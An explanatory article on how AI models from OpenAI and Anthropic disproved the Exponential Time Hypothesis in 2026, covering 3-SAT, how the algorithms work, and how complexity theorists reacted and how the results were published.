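# Human expertise and collaboration between AI companies and academia after the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

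## What was the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and how was it disproved?

The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was a conjecture in theoretical computer science that every algorithm for 3-SAT, a logical puzzle, has a running time that grows exponentially with the number of variables in the puzzle. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi of the University of California San Diego proposed it in 1999, and researchers later derived many theorems from it. On 26 October 2026, two AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, each announced that an internal model had disproved it. Each disproof is an algorithm that runs faster than ETH allowed, though only on inputs too large for anyone to write down. The result has intensified a dispute about what role human researchers now have, and about who should check, interpret and receive credit for what AI systems find.

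### 3-SAT and the cost of searching

3-SAT starts from a list of variables, each of which can be true or false, and a list of clauses, each of which names at most three conditions on those variables. A clause holds when at least one of its conditions holds. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause hold at once. A small formula with three variables and three clauses might be:

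(x₁ or not x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

Setting all three variables to false satisfies the formula, because each clause contains a "not" term, which is then true. Two more of the eight possible assignments also satisfy it. Adding enough clauses would leave no assignment that does.

It is quick to check whether a proposed assignment satisfies a 3-SAT formula, but finding a satisfying assignment seems hard. Problems whose solutions are quick to check form the class NP, and 3-SAT is NP-complete, which means every other problem in NP can be translated into it efficiently. A fast method for 3-SAT would therefore also solve many problems in scheduling, circuit design and elsewhere quickly.

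The obvious method is brute force, which tries every assignment. Each extra variable doubles the number of assignments, so n variables have 2^n, which is 1,024 for ten variables and about 10^30 for a hundred. Computer scientists compare methods by how the number of steps grows with n. A polynomial running time grows as a fixed power of n, such as n³. An exponential one has the form 2^(δn) for some fixed δ above zero. Subexponential time here means 2^o(n), where o(n) stands for any quantity whose ratio to n approaches zero as n grows, such as the square root of n.

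| Steps | n = 100 | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n³ (polynomial) | 10^6 | 10^12 | 10^18 |
| 2^√n (subexponential) | about 10^3 | about 10^30 | about 10^301 |
| 2^(n/10) (exponential) | about 10^3 | about 10^301 | about 10^30,103 |
| 2^n (brute force) | about 10^30 | about 10^3,010 | about 10^301,030 |

With 100 variables, algorithms that take 2^√n and 2^(n/10) steps are equally fast. With more variables, the 2^√n algorithm is faster, but at 10,000 variables it still needs 2^100 steps, which is too many to run. A subexponential algorithm can therefore be a large theoretical advance without helping anyone who has a formula to solve.

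Researchers had found algorithms faster than brute force long before 2026. Timon Hertli showed in 2011 that a randomised algorithm known as PPSZ solves 3-SAT in about 1.308^n steps, or 2^(0.39n). Each such advance lowered the coefficient of n in the exponent, and ETH claimed that this coefficient could not be brought arbitrarily close to zero. Formally, let s₃ be the infimum (the greatest lower bound) of all numbers δ for which some algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(δn), ignoring polynomial factors. ETH states that s₃ > 0. Nobody expected a proof soon, because it would also have shown that P, the class of problems with polynomial-time algorithms, differs from NP, but a fast enough algorithm for 3-SAT would be sufficient to disprove ETH.

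### What researchers built on it

ETH was useful because nobody knows how to prove outright that problems like 3-SAT are hard. Researchers instead prove conditional lower bounds, which show that a problem has no fast algorithm if some unproved assumption is true. *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* (2026), which refutes a different assumption of this kind, defends the practice, arguing that the hypotheses served as markers of the frontier of known algorithms and never as dogmas. Anyone who wanted a faster method for some problem therefore knew which hypothesis to attack first.

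A standard example is 3-Colouring, the problem of giving each point of a network one of three colours so that no two linked points share a colour. The argument has three steps.

1. Take a 3-SAT formula with n variables and m clauses, and build a network from it: two points for each variable (one for "true", one for "false"), a handful of points for each clause, and three extra points that fix what the colours mean. One can wire these so that a valid colouring exists exactly when the formula has a satisfying assignment. The network has a number of points proportional to n + m.
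2. Since m can be much larger than n, first apply the sparsification lemma of Impagliazzo, Paturi and Francis Zane. It splits any 3-SAT formula into at most 2^(ηn) formulas, each with a number of clauses proportional to n, and η can be as small as one likes.
3. Suppose that 3-Colouring had a subexponential algorithm. Running it on the network for each of the split formulas would solve 3-SAT in time 2^(ηn) × 2^o(n). Since η can be arbitrarily small, s₃ would be zero, against ETH.

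So if ETH is true, 3-Colouring needs exponential time. Every step of that argument is still valid, but ETH is false, so the argument no longer gives any reason to believe its conclusion. The conclusion is also false. Two true-or-false variables can encode the colour of a point, and a clause of at most four conditions can forbid a given colour at both ends of a link, so 3-Colouring on N points becomes a satisfiability problem with 2N variables. The new algorithms handle clauses of any fixed width, so they also solve 3-Colouring in subexponential time. If a problem can't be translated back into satisfiability with so few variables, the old lower bound is no longer supported, but a faster algorithm may or may not exist.

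Researchers can recover much of what depended on ETH, according to Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*. The paper returns to an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis that Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt proposed in 1990, and proves it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. The new algorithms are much slower than that. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve 3-Colouring even in time 2^(n^0.99), and the reductions that researchers built for ETH carry over with a similarly small loss. The loss sometimes matters, because the weaker hypothesis does not distinguish between running times that differ only by logarithmic factors in the exponent, and some of the sharpest ETH results concerned those factors. The Satisfiability Hypothesis is also unproved, as ETH was, and the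 paper includes a section on what to fall back on if it fails too.

The stronger version of the conjecture, the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis (SETH), has also been disproved. k-SAT is the problem with up to k conditions in a clause, and sₖ is the number that corresponds to s₃. Wider clauses can only make the problem harder, so the sₖ never decrease as k grows. SETH was the conjecture that they approach 1, which means that no algorithm would reduce the exponent of brute force by the same fixed fraction for every k. In 2015, for example, Arturs Backurs and Piotr Indyk relied on SETH to argue that the textbook quadratic-time method for measuring how far two strings differ is close to the best possible. Both companies' algorithms work for every fixed k, as *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026) notes, so every sₖ is zero and their limit is zero rather than 1.

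Brunner and colleagues point out that one relative of SETH remains open. Under this hypothesis, no algorithm can solve satisfiability for formulas with unlimited clause width in 2^((1−ε)n) steps times a polynomial in the number of clauses. They also note that nobody has a sparsification lemma for such formulas, so the usual method can't derive bounds like the one for 3-Colouring from this hypothesis.

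### The two announcements

OpenAI's model made the core discovery behind its disproof on 16 October 2026, according to *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026). By the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean. The manuscript, *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*, is dated 17 October, with a revision dated 25 October. OpenAI asked outside academics to organise the work of understanding the disproof, then made it public on 26 October in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, alongside one result in harmonic analysis and one in quantum field theory. Anthropic announced its own disproof the same day in *A 2^o(n) time algorithm for 3-SAT*, which lists the model Claude as its author.

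Lean is a proof assistant. A user writes the definitions, the theorem and every step of the proof in a formal language, and the software accepts the proof only if each step follows from what came before. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* recounts how engineers have used similar tools to verify cryptographic libraries, compilers and operating systems. Translating a proof into such a language used to be slow even for experts, because ordinary mathematical writing leaves out much that a computer needs. A day is very short for a proof of about sixty pages. SiliconANGLE reports that Anthropic similarly took 11 days to formalise a proof by Andrew Wiles, when mathematicians had expected the work to take several years. According to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both told the journal *Science* that Lean had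 verified their ETH results. OpenAI's Lean theorem has a somewhat weaker bound than its paper, but it still refutes ETH.

OpenAI's main theorem does more than ETH's refutation required. The algorithm counts all the satisfying assignments of a formula, where 3-SAT asks only whether the count is above zero. It makes no random choices and never errs. Its memory use grows only polynomially, and it handles clauses of any fixed width k. Apart from a polynomial factor, it takes time

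2^O(n log log n / √log n),

where O(…) hides a constant that depends on k. To see that this is subexponential, divide the exponent by n. What remains is log log n / √log n, which tends to zero. It gets there very slowly: with natural logarithms the ratio is about 0.71 for a million variables, 0.36 for 10^100 and 0.16 for 10^1000, before one multiplies by the hidden constant. For formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable the log log n factor disappears. Anthropic's theorem has the same form, and either one makes s₃ equal to zero.

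Further proofs followed within weeks. *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #SAT* (2026) cites a November paper in which Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass present what they call an elementary refutation of ETH.

### How the algorithms work

The body of OpenAI's paper relies on interpolation, which means recovering a curve from some of its points. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) gives the clearest account, written for readers who know school algebra.

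One can count a formula's satisfying assignments by scoring each clause 1 if an assignment satisfies it and 0 if not, multiplying the scores, and adding up the products over all assignments. If the variables fell into two groups, with no clause containing variables from both, one could count the satisfying assignments for each group separately and multiply the two counts. For a hundred variables split evenly, that would take 2 × 2^50 trials instead of 2^100. Hard formulas do not split this way because their clauses link all the variables densely together.

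OpenAI's algorithm therefore embeds the formula in a family of related formulas, indexed by a number T that Dias and Lima compare to the position of a dial. Setting T = 0 gives the original formula. At certain other values of T, the web does separate into small groups. The total is a polynomial in T, so enough information about the total at those other values determines it at T = 0.

The worked example has two clauses, "x₁ or x₂" and "x₂ or x₃", which share x₂. Five of the eight assignments satisfy both. If x₂ is replaced by the blend (1−T)x₂ + Tx₃ in the second clause alone, the total becomes 5 − 2T, a straight line in T with slope −2. At T = 1 the second clause reads "x₃ or x₃", so the two clauses no longer share a variable and can be counted separately. Three assignments of x₁ and x₂ satisfy the first clause and one value of x₃ satisfies the second, which gives 3 × 1 = 3. The counting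 is done at T = 1, where it is easy, and following the line back from 3 to T = 0 gives 5, the count for the original formula.

In a large formula the curve has a high degree, and no single value of T cuts every link. OpenAI's construction handles the remaining links by recording a few summaries of each group, such as how many of its variables are true, for use in other groups' clauses. The algorithm tries every combination of summary values, and for each combination the groups are independent again. It also computes slopes, slopes of slopes and so on at each splitting value of T, so it needs fewer of these values. The construction has to balance group size, summaries and slopes, because smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer summaries means computing more slopes.

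Most of the technical work goes into keeping all the computational overheads low at once. The construction splits n variables into r groups of at most 2n/r variables each, with r growing roughly as √log n / (log log n)². Searching one group takes about 2^(2n/r) steps. Because r grows without limit, however slowly, the share of the variables in any one exhaustive search shrinks toward zero, and ETH fails. The resulting time bound is slightly weaker than the one in the main theorem, which the paper proves in an appendix using a different method based on tensor networks.

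A tensor network is a collection of tables linked by shared indices. Contracting it means multiplying matching entries and summing over all values of the indices, and matrix multiplication is the simplest case. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) describes how the algorithm starts by turning the counting problem into a network of K tables in which every pair shares a string of bits. Brute force would try all 2^S settings of the S bits. Anthropic's algorithm instead takes the tests that the two copies of a shared string agree, and rewrites their product as an exact sum of terms, some added and some subtracted. Each term can be contracted with little computation, using its own contraction order. The algorithm then merges groups of tables and applies the same rewriting to the smaller network.

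The square root in the running time comes from this recursion. Each level squares K, the number of tables the method can handle, and divides the exponent per bit by about √2. Squaring K doubles log K, so the exponent per bit is proportional to 1/√(log K).

The two disproofs, in OpenAI's appendix and Anthropic's paper, both contract tensor networks recursively and reach the same form of bound. But OpenAI's algorithm recovers the count by a form of interpolation, while Anthropic's cancels signed terms. Majdoddin also found that Anthropic's algorithm belongs to the class of "rewrite-and-merge" methods for which he could prove limits, while OpenAI's does not. They look like two proofs of one theorem, as one would expect if the models reached it independently, and *The Hyperclique Hypothesis is False* describes them as having done so.

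### What does not follow

The disproof does not show that P equals NP. That would take a polynomial-time algorithm, and the running time 2^(n log log n / √log n) eventually exceeds every polynomial. In the Chinese-language news report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, 许 (2026) called the result an important step towards settling P versus NP. That is generous, because ETH was a much stronger claim than P ≠ NP, and disproving it leaves P versus NP unresolved.

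Anthropic's algorithm does not give anyone a faster solver in practice. Voss reports that it beats brute force only beyond 10^10000 variables. Majdoddin cites a remark in Anthropic's paper that the bound in the number of clauses m beats trying all assignments only when log m is above 8000, which is about 10^2,400 clauses if the logarithm is to base two. Voss's figure is closer to 2^33858, or about 10^10,192, which Majdoddin computed for formulas with exactly as many clauses as variables. A separate calculation from Anthropic's Lean development gave the same value, so Voss's figure probably describes only sparse formulas. For 3-SAT in general, Majdoddin estimates the threshold at 2^(2.2 × 10^12) variables, a number with more than 600 billion digits.

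OpenAI's algorithms are no more usable. In *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, Szeider worked out from OpenAI's own settings that the interpolation algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^(10^10) variables, and the tensor algorithm is exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. Dias and Lima calculated that, for formulas with few clauses per variable, the tensor algorithm's proved running time drops below 2^n only when the number of variables and clauses has more than a billion binary digits. All of these numbers are far larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is roughly 10^80.

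Within days, Majdoddin used better bookkeeping to lower the crossover for Anthropic's algorithm on sparse formulas from 2^33858 clauses to about 2^420. He also argues that bookkeeping can't close the remaining gap, because in his cost model no algorithm built on the same grid pattern can gain on general 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables. A different idea might do better. Both companies' papers state that their algorithms were never meant to be run. The programs that engineers use to solve satisfiability problems exploit the structure of particular formulas and often handle very large ones, so a new worst-case bound doesn't affect them.

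The same numbers protect encryption. Recovering a secret key can be written as a 3-SAT formula, but on any formula small enough for a computer to store, OpenAI's algorithms are just exhaustive search and Anthropic's proved bound offers no gain. Cryptographers have also dealt with subexponential attacks for decades. The best classical methods for factoring large numbers, the problem behind the widely used RSA system, are subexponential, and cryptographers responded by choosing longer keys.

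## Why did the disproof unsettle researchers?

Some researchers had lost the premise of their own papers, and some began to doubt the judgement of a field that had trusted ETH. Others could not keep up with the flow of AI results, or feared for jobs and funding, but these worries had little to do with ETH in particular. The alarm also had little to do with what the disproof lets people compute, because nobody will ever run either algorithm on a formula of practical interest.

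### Papers that lost their premise

Researchers who had built on the hypothesis reacted most bluntly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Challenge 27-Year Hypothesis* (Cole, 2026) quotes Peter Jonsson, a professor at Linköping University, who said that much of his work was "dead". Jonsson was due to present a paper two weeks later at the IEEE Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science, a leading theory conference, and expected speakers to begin with "ETH is false, half of my paper does not work". Daniel Lokshtanov of the University of California, Santa Barbara said that around 50 of his published papers could become "pointless" or need another look. Thore Husfeldt of the IT University of Copenhagen said, "As far as I can tell, it's now all irrelevant."

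They were dismayed but also saw value in the disproof. Husfeldt called it a "once-in-a-generation result", and Jonsson said that researchers learn a lot from such an upset and that this is what science is about. Cole's article is short and wrongly places the two researchers who proposed ETH at Santa Barbara instead of San Diego, so it may also have left out some of the quotations' context.

Some of ETH's consequences may still hold, so "all irrelevant" is too strong. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), which the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow posted on the blog Computational Complexity two days after the announcements, gives examples of what ETH had implied. One concerns cliques, groups of points in a network that are all linked to each other. If ETH were true, no algorithm could find a clique of k points among n in time f(k)·n^o(k), for any function f, so trying every set of k points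 would be close to the best possible. Fortnow points out that this may still be true even though ETH is false. The disproof gives no faster algorithm for Subset Sum or the Travelling Salesman problem, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. Their best algorithms still take roughly 2^(n/2) and 2^n steps, respectively.

Many of the old reductions also work under Brunner and colleagues' weaker hypothesis, with some loss of precision, so Lokshtanov's papers can probably be repaired rather than discarded. But a theorem that depends on an assumption is worth proving only if the assumption is likely to last. Bill Gasarch, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Fortnow, had just published a guide to computational intractability with Erik Demaine and Mohammad Hajiaghayi, and Fortnow called the book "badly timed". When Gasarch suggested replacement conjectures on 1 November,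 he joked that one of them would hold until an AI found a slightly faster algorithm. Someone choosing a research programme for the next ten years could reasonably worry about that possibility.

Researchers can be pleased when AI helps answer their open questions. In *Open No More*, Fortnow (2026) describes taking his doctoral thesis off the shelf after a paper answered a question he had asked there in 1989. He presents this as good news, along with other questions of his that people had solved with the help of AI. The disproof of ETH was different because it removed the reason for believing theorems that people had already published.

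### How firmly had experts believed it?

The disproof of ETH removed the support for every result that assumed it. It also suggested that experts' intuition was wrong, to the extent that they believed ETH rather than merely finding it useful. If a model had proved ETH instead, the proof would have made those results unconditional and confirmed the judgement of the experts who believed it.

The best evidence that researchers believed ETH is a note that Gasarch wrote about two years before the disproof and left unpublished until Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026). He wrote that "ETH is widely believed" and that he believed it himself. Hindsight can't have influenced the note, since he wrote it before anyone knew the answer, but it is still one person's report of what his colleagues thought.

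In the note, Gasarch also acknowledged how little supported the belief in ETH. For P ≠ NP, he gave two reasons besides his own opinion. Many people had tried and failed to find a fast algorithm for an NP-complete problem, and a fast algorithm for one would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. He found the second reason more compelling. It rests on the Cook–Levin theorem, which established that satisfiability is NP-complete. For ETH he had only the failed attempts, and he wished for a similar theorem to support them.

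The same reasoning led Gasarch to a wrong conclusion three times within a month. 3SUM is the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, and APSP is the problem of finding the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. Researchers widely believed that no algorithm could improve on the exponents of the standard methods, which take about n² and n³ steps. Anthropic found algorithms with exponents of 1.9992 and 2.9995. Gasarch's fourth favourite assumption, the Unique Games Conjecture about the difficulty of finding even approximate solutions, turned out to be true, so he scored himself one out of four.

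Researchers' frequent use of ETH is weak evidence that they firmly believed it. 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026), a sensational Chinese news report, counts hundreds of papers that assume the hypothesis. But an author can prove that ETH implies something without being sure ETH is true, and can defend such hypotheses as markers of the limits of current knowledge without believing them. Ryan Williams of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), whom OpenAI asked to help explain its proof, had already refuted one version of ETH, according to Cole. According to the Chinese report, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, called the result the biggest surprise he had seen in 20 years, though he has an obvious interest in saying so.

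Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist at the University of Texas at Austin, supplied numbers that allow a rough check. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. If P equals NP, then ETH is certainly false. It follows from the rules of probability that

P(P = NP, given that ETH is false) = P(P = NP) / P(ETH is false),

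where both probabilities on the right are the ones held before the news. Aaronson's figures make the left side 5% and the numerator 3%, so his earlier probability that ETH was false would have been 60%. Someone equally sure of P ≠ NP but 90% sure of ETH would have ended up with a 30% chance that P equals NP.

This evidence is suggestive at best, because Aaronson's percentages were offhand and he learned more than just that ETH is false. An algorithm that barely beats exponential time is weak evidence for a polynomial one, so even a firm believer in ETH could have shifted their estimate by two points. Still, the figures show that he could accept the disproof without giving up the belief that matters most in his field.

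Experts have also made the opposite mistake of expecting an algorithm that does not exist. The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the smallest number such that two n-by-n tables of numbers can be multiplied in about n^ω steps. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues who were extremely confident that ω is 2. In November OpenAI proved that it is 9/4. Aaronson had doubted the consensus, but only because he saw no strong argument for either side.

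*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) describes a case in which an expert's guess about the method was also wrong. The problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower bound from four to five with a network of 1,581 points. When Gasarch heard that OpenAI had raised it to six, he assumed that a clever search had found a bigger network. The proof instead showed that any valid five-colouring would yield another with a regularity property called weak measurability, and then that no such colouring exists.

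The disproof damaged the credibility of expert judgement, but in a fairly specific way. The main evidence for ETH had been failed attempts by talented people, and those failures turned out to reflect the methods people had tried more than the problem itself. The case for P ≠ NP also rests partly on failed attempts, but structural arguments support it too.

### Too many results at once

TechRadar's *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't slow science paper blitz*, from 31 October, quotes academics who called OpenAI's stream of discoveries a "giant bomb" and the pace of change "psychologically taxing". Others found the breakthroughs "fantastic", and one comment was "really cool and terrible at the same time". These comments were about the whole stream of results, which included the disproof of ETH.

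It is hard to separate the effect of ETH's disproof from that of other recent results, because researchers interviewed at the end of October were reacting to all of them. OpenAI announced the disproof alongside two other results, and the 3SUM and APSP algorithms had appeared the same month. Three weeks earlier, OpenAI had released 372 results in one day. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge, says that more than three dozen mathematicians described that release in words such as overwhelming, surreal and unprecedented. Fortnow wrote at the time that, if the proofs held up, theoretical computer science had advanced more in 24 hours than in the previous three decades.

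Researchers coped with the long ETH proof itself better than such language suggests. 许 reports that Impagliazzo found the first version OpenAI sent him completely unreadable. But within two days, by 28 October, Ryan O'Donnell of Carnegie Mellon University and Shiva Kintali had each posted a simpler follow-up proof with a weaker bound, and Computational Complexity was recommending O'Donnell's as the place to start. Bernardo Subercaseaux had also noticed a consequence for Turing machines, the standard formal model of a computer. If a machine that is allowed to guess can solve a problem in T steps, an ordinary machine can solve it in 2^o(T) steps without guessing.

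Experts can do this for only a few results at a time, and they can lose track of the rest. In November, for example, Yupan Liu posted a proof, found partly with AI, that quantum interactive protocols with two messages are as powerful as those with any polynomial number of messages. Aaronson thinks it would have ranked among the top complexity results of 2025, but a few days after it appeared, he had to remind himself that it had happened.

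### Jobs, students and funding

Researchers feared for their careers long before the disproof. Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) takes its title from a slide Fortnow saw at a mathematics conference in Seattle in January 2025, where the use of AI in mathematics caused more discussion and angst than anything else. The angst then was mostly about what might come next, but by the summer of 2026 mathematicians were complaining about the present. Howlett's *Mathematicians confront the AI apocalypse* reports a lecture that Terence Tao, the best-known living mathematician, gave in Philadelphia on 24 July, days after Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture. Tao spoke of "a crisis in our mathematical values and practices". Andrew Sutherland of MIT told Howlett that mathematicians might be the canary in the coal mine for many other professions.

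Howlett also explains the threat to young researchers. A few months earlier, any one of that summer's AI results could have earned a young mathematician a prominent publication and a tenure-track job. Hiring committees had treated a solved problem as a sign of talent. If a model can solve the same problem, the solution is weaker evidence of the researcher's talent, even if the researcher did the work alone.

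The shortage of posts has other causes. Fortune (2026) reported in July that cuts to the National Science Foundation had reduced federal funding for mathematics research in the United States by roughly 72%. Admissions to doctoral programmes at top research universities were down 15%, the second fall in a row, and George Washington University planned to admit no funded doctoral students in mathematics. These cuts began before AI threatened anyone's job, but they leave students less able to wait and see.

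Students have the most to lose, but they are nearly absent from these accounts, which come mainly from established professors. They appear mostly through supervisors such as Aaronson, who wrote in September that he no longer had any idea what to tell his graduate students about their careers. According to 许, Bart Jansen of Eindhoven University of Technology said the run of results makes one think about the future of mathematics, of algorithms and of academia as a whole.

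A larger body of data addresses a different question. *Science at the Frontier*, which OpenAI published on 16 November, examines how more than 1,800 scientists use ChatGPT in their research. According to OpenAI's *Science* page, the findings cover daily workflows, reported productivity and expectations for discovery. OpenAI was studying the use of its own product, and on the day it published the study it offered 200,000 researchers free access to its best models. People who use ChatGPT in their research are likely to think better of it than colleagues who avoid it, and self-reported productivity is not a measurement of output. The study may be a fair guide to how scientists who use ChatGPT work with it, but it can't show how common the complexity theorists' distress is or whether the disproof of ETH made it worse.

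### Aaronson's position, September to November

Aaronson has described his reaction at more length than most. *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (Aaronson, 2026) appeared on 15 September, a week after news that AI had helped to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. In it, he wrote that he did not expect ever again to prove a theorem "because I'm actually needed to prove it", and that if he proved any more, it would be for enjoyment or edification. He wrote this six weeks before the ETH announcements, so the disproof can't have caused his reaction.

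The statement is a forecast, and there was still good reason to doubt it in September. Aaronson estimated that OpenAI had spent at least 15 million dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes, and Fortnow noted that in October its model solved fewer than one in ten of the problems it was given. Humans could still be needed for problems that were too obscure to justify the expense or too hard for the model.

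That reply had weakened by 24 November. In a post that day, Aaronson described a paper by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, who found a method for connecting all the points of a network using the links with the lowest total weight. The method makes no random choices and runs in time proportional to the size of the network. Researchers had wanted such a method for decades, and Aaronson's wife Dana had spent about two years on the problem. Khanna, Putterman and Song say that the main ideas were generated entirely by GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI sells to the public. They checked the argument, then simplified and clarified it.

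In the same post, Aaronson celebrates both companies' proofs that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded since the late 1970s as a warm-up for the harder problem. The proofs raised his confidence in P ≠ NP again, to 96%.

By the next day OpenAI had also settled ω, and he wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". The manner of the progress struck him as much as its speed. Old questions that used to yield "a drip-drip-drip of clues" over many years were now getting answers. He told readers they could despise the companies "for bulldozing our garden" or love them for opening a new vista, so long as they did not deny what was happening.

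Between September and November, Aaronson's attention moved from who proves theorems to who understands them. In *The Mathocalypse*, published in October, Aaronson (2026) argued for keeping human understanding central, because mathematicians who grasped the ideas in the new papers could do all sorts of new things with them. On 25 November he wrote that understanding the solutions might take years. Human experts therefore have plenty to do for now, provided that people still want to understand the solutions themselves. In the October post, he had already allowed for the possibility of handing that job to the models too.

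## How did OpenAI divide the work of understanding its results with academics?

When OpenAI announced the disproof of ETH, it described its manuscripts as "raw research data" and asked academics to turn them into scientific understanding. It had asked outside experts to act as shepherds, who would organise groups to work through the new results. The shepherds also advised OpenAI on how to publish, and their advice differed for mathematics, computer science and physics.

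The comparison with raw data is only partly apt, because a proof that Lean has accepted already establishes a theorem, while measurements establish very little until someone analyses them. The manuscripts lacked a readable account of why the arguments work and what else their ideas can be used for. Scientists also expect raw data to come with a description of how they were produced and to be open to inspection by any colleague. OpenAI's releases have met these expectations unevenly.

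### The release of 6 October

The shepherds were new, but three weeks earlier OpenAI had published AI-written mathematics on a much larger scale. On 6 October it posted 722 papers on the code-sharing site GitHub, all written by a model it had not released. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the papers into 372 groups. An advisory group that included the mathematician Timothy Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten had recommended the release. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the advisers calling the release "the beginning, not the completion".

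*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) surveyed the collection within four days. By OpenAI's count, the model fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and settled special cases of another 27%. About a fifth of the results were counterexamples, and most of the others proved or disproved a general statement. Complete Lean proofs accompanied 42% of the results. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal at the frontier of mathematics.

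They also found that OpenAI had disclosed little about how the model worked. OpenAI released its prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs. But it did state how many problems it had tried. Without that number, readers could not have worked out that the model succeeded on about 9% of them, and the successes alone would have made it seem much more reliable.

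Understanding the released results took far more work than producing them. Leech and colleagues estimated that an average result took about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, OpenAI's expensive subscription, or very roughly 100 to 1,000 dollars of computing. If an expert needed only one week to understand each result, the whole collection would take one person more than seven years, and a week is optimistic for results that specialists had failed to find themselves.

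Some mathematicians objected to OpenAI releasing the results at all. Aaronson quotes a statement by the Association for Human Mathematics, which condemned OpenAI and complained that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done." He thought the complaint absurd, and imagined the Cambridge mathematician G. H. Hardy asking the self-taught Srinivasa Ramanujan who had requested all his strange new identities. The comparison answers the claim that unrequested results are unwelcome, but it doesn't address the number of results, since Hardy had only one Ramanujan to keep up with. Aaronson still wanted mathematicians and theorists to press the companies to behave better.

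Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*, adds that an advisory group that had worked with OpenAI had already spoken out against private companies using unreleased models to make breakthroughs. This is consistent with the advice to publish, because someone could disapprove of how OpenAI had obtained the results and still want everyone to see them once they existed.

On 26 October OpenAI announced three results instead of 372, and it consulted specialists in each subject before publication. It also said it did not "seek academic credit" for what its internal models discover. Constantin Kogler of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton preferred the slower pace, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布三项重大科学突破，科研界却不满其成果发布方式* (2026), a Chinese summary of interviews by The Verge. But he objected that OpenAI shared one of the three results only with people it had chosen,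 whereas anyone could read all the papers on 6 October.

### Three results, three strategies

The table compares what each release made public on the day, and who was to organise the work of understanding it.

| Release | Public on the day | Who organises the interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 372 results (6 October) | All 722 papers | Nobody in particular |
| OpenAI, Kakeya conjecture (26 October) | The AI-written argument | Researchers, by themselves |
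| OpenAI, ETH (26 October) | The paper and a Lean proof | Impagliazzo, Paturi and Williams |
| OpenAI, quantum field theory (26 October) | An announcement only | A group of outside experts |
| Anthropic, ETH (26 October) | The paper and a Lean proof | Nobody in particular |

The mathematical result settles the Kakeya conjecture in every dimension. A Kakeya set contains a needle of fixed length pointing in every direction. Such a set can have zero volume, but under the conjecture it must still have the full dimension of the space around it. OpenAI's model reached this result through the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how smooth waves are on average over a period of time. On the shepherds' advice, OpenAI published the AI-written argument at once and left researchers to organise the work of interpreting it themselves. The field was probably well able to do so, because some specialists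 already knew the problem well and mainly needed the text. Hong Wang had won a Fields Medal earlier in the year, partly for proving the three-dimensional case.

For ETH, OpenAI published the paper and supported an outside group that would lead in explaining it. Many more people had a stake in this result. Novaknown reports that Anthropic counted more than 800 papers that assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. The researchers who wrote them need to know which of their theorems they can save, and most are not specialists in the techniques that the new algorithms use. A central place for questions is more useful to a large, scattered group than to a few experts on one conjecture.

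The physics result concerns quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have calculated with this theory for decades without a proof that it exists as a consistent mathematical object. OpenAI announced such a proof for quantum chromodynamics and for a completion of the Standard Model, the wider theory of particles and forces. The proof did not solve the "mass gap" part of the related Millennium Prize problem. For this result, the shepherds' group chose, in OpenAI's words as quoted by Pearl, to "hold off on releasing the AI-produced artifacts" and to write up the result themselves.

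There is a reasonable case for that choice. The first manuscript on a result tends to set the terms researchers use and what they consider important, and physicists may find another physicist's account more useful than hundreds of pages of machine-written argument. But the group could have written its account after OpenAI posted the original. Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, asked The Verge why OpenAI could not release the proofs at the same time as it set up a group to explain them.

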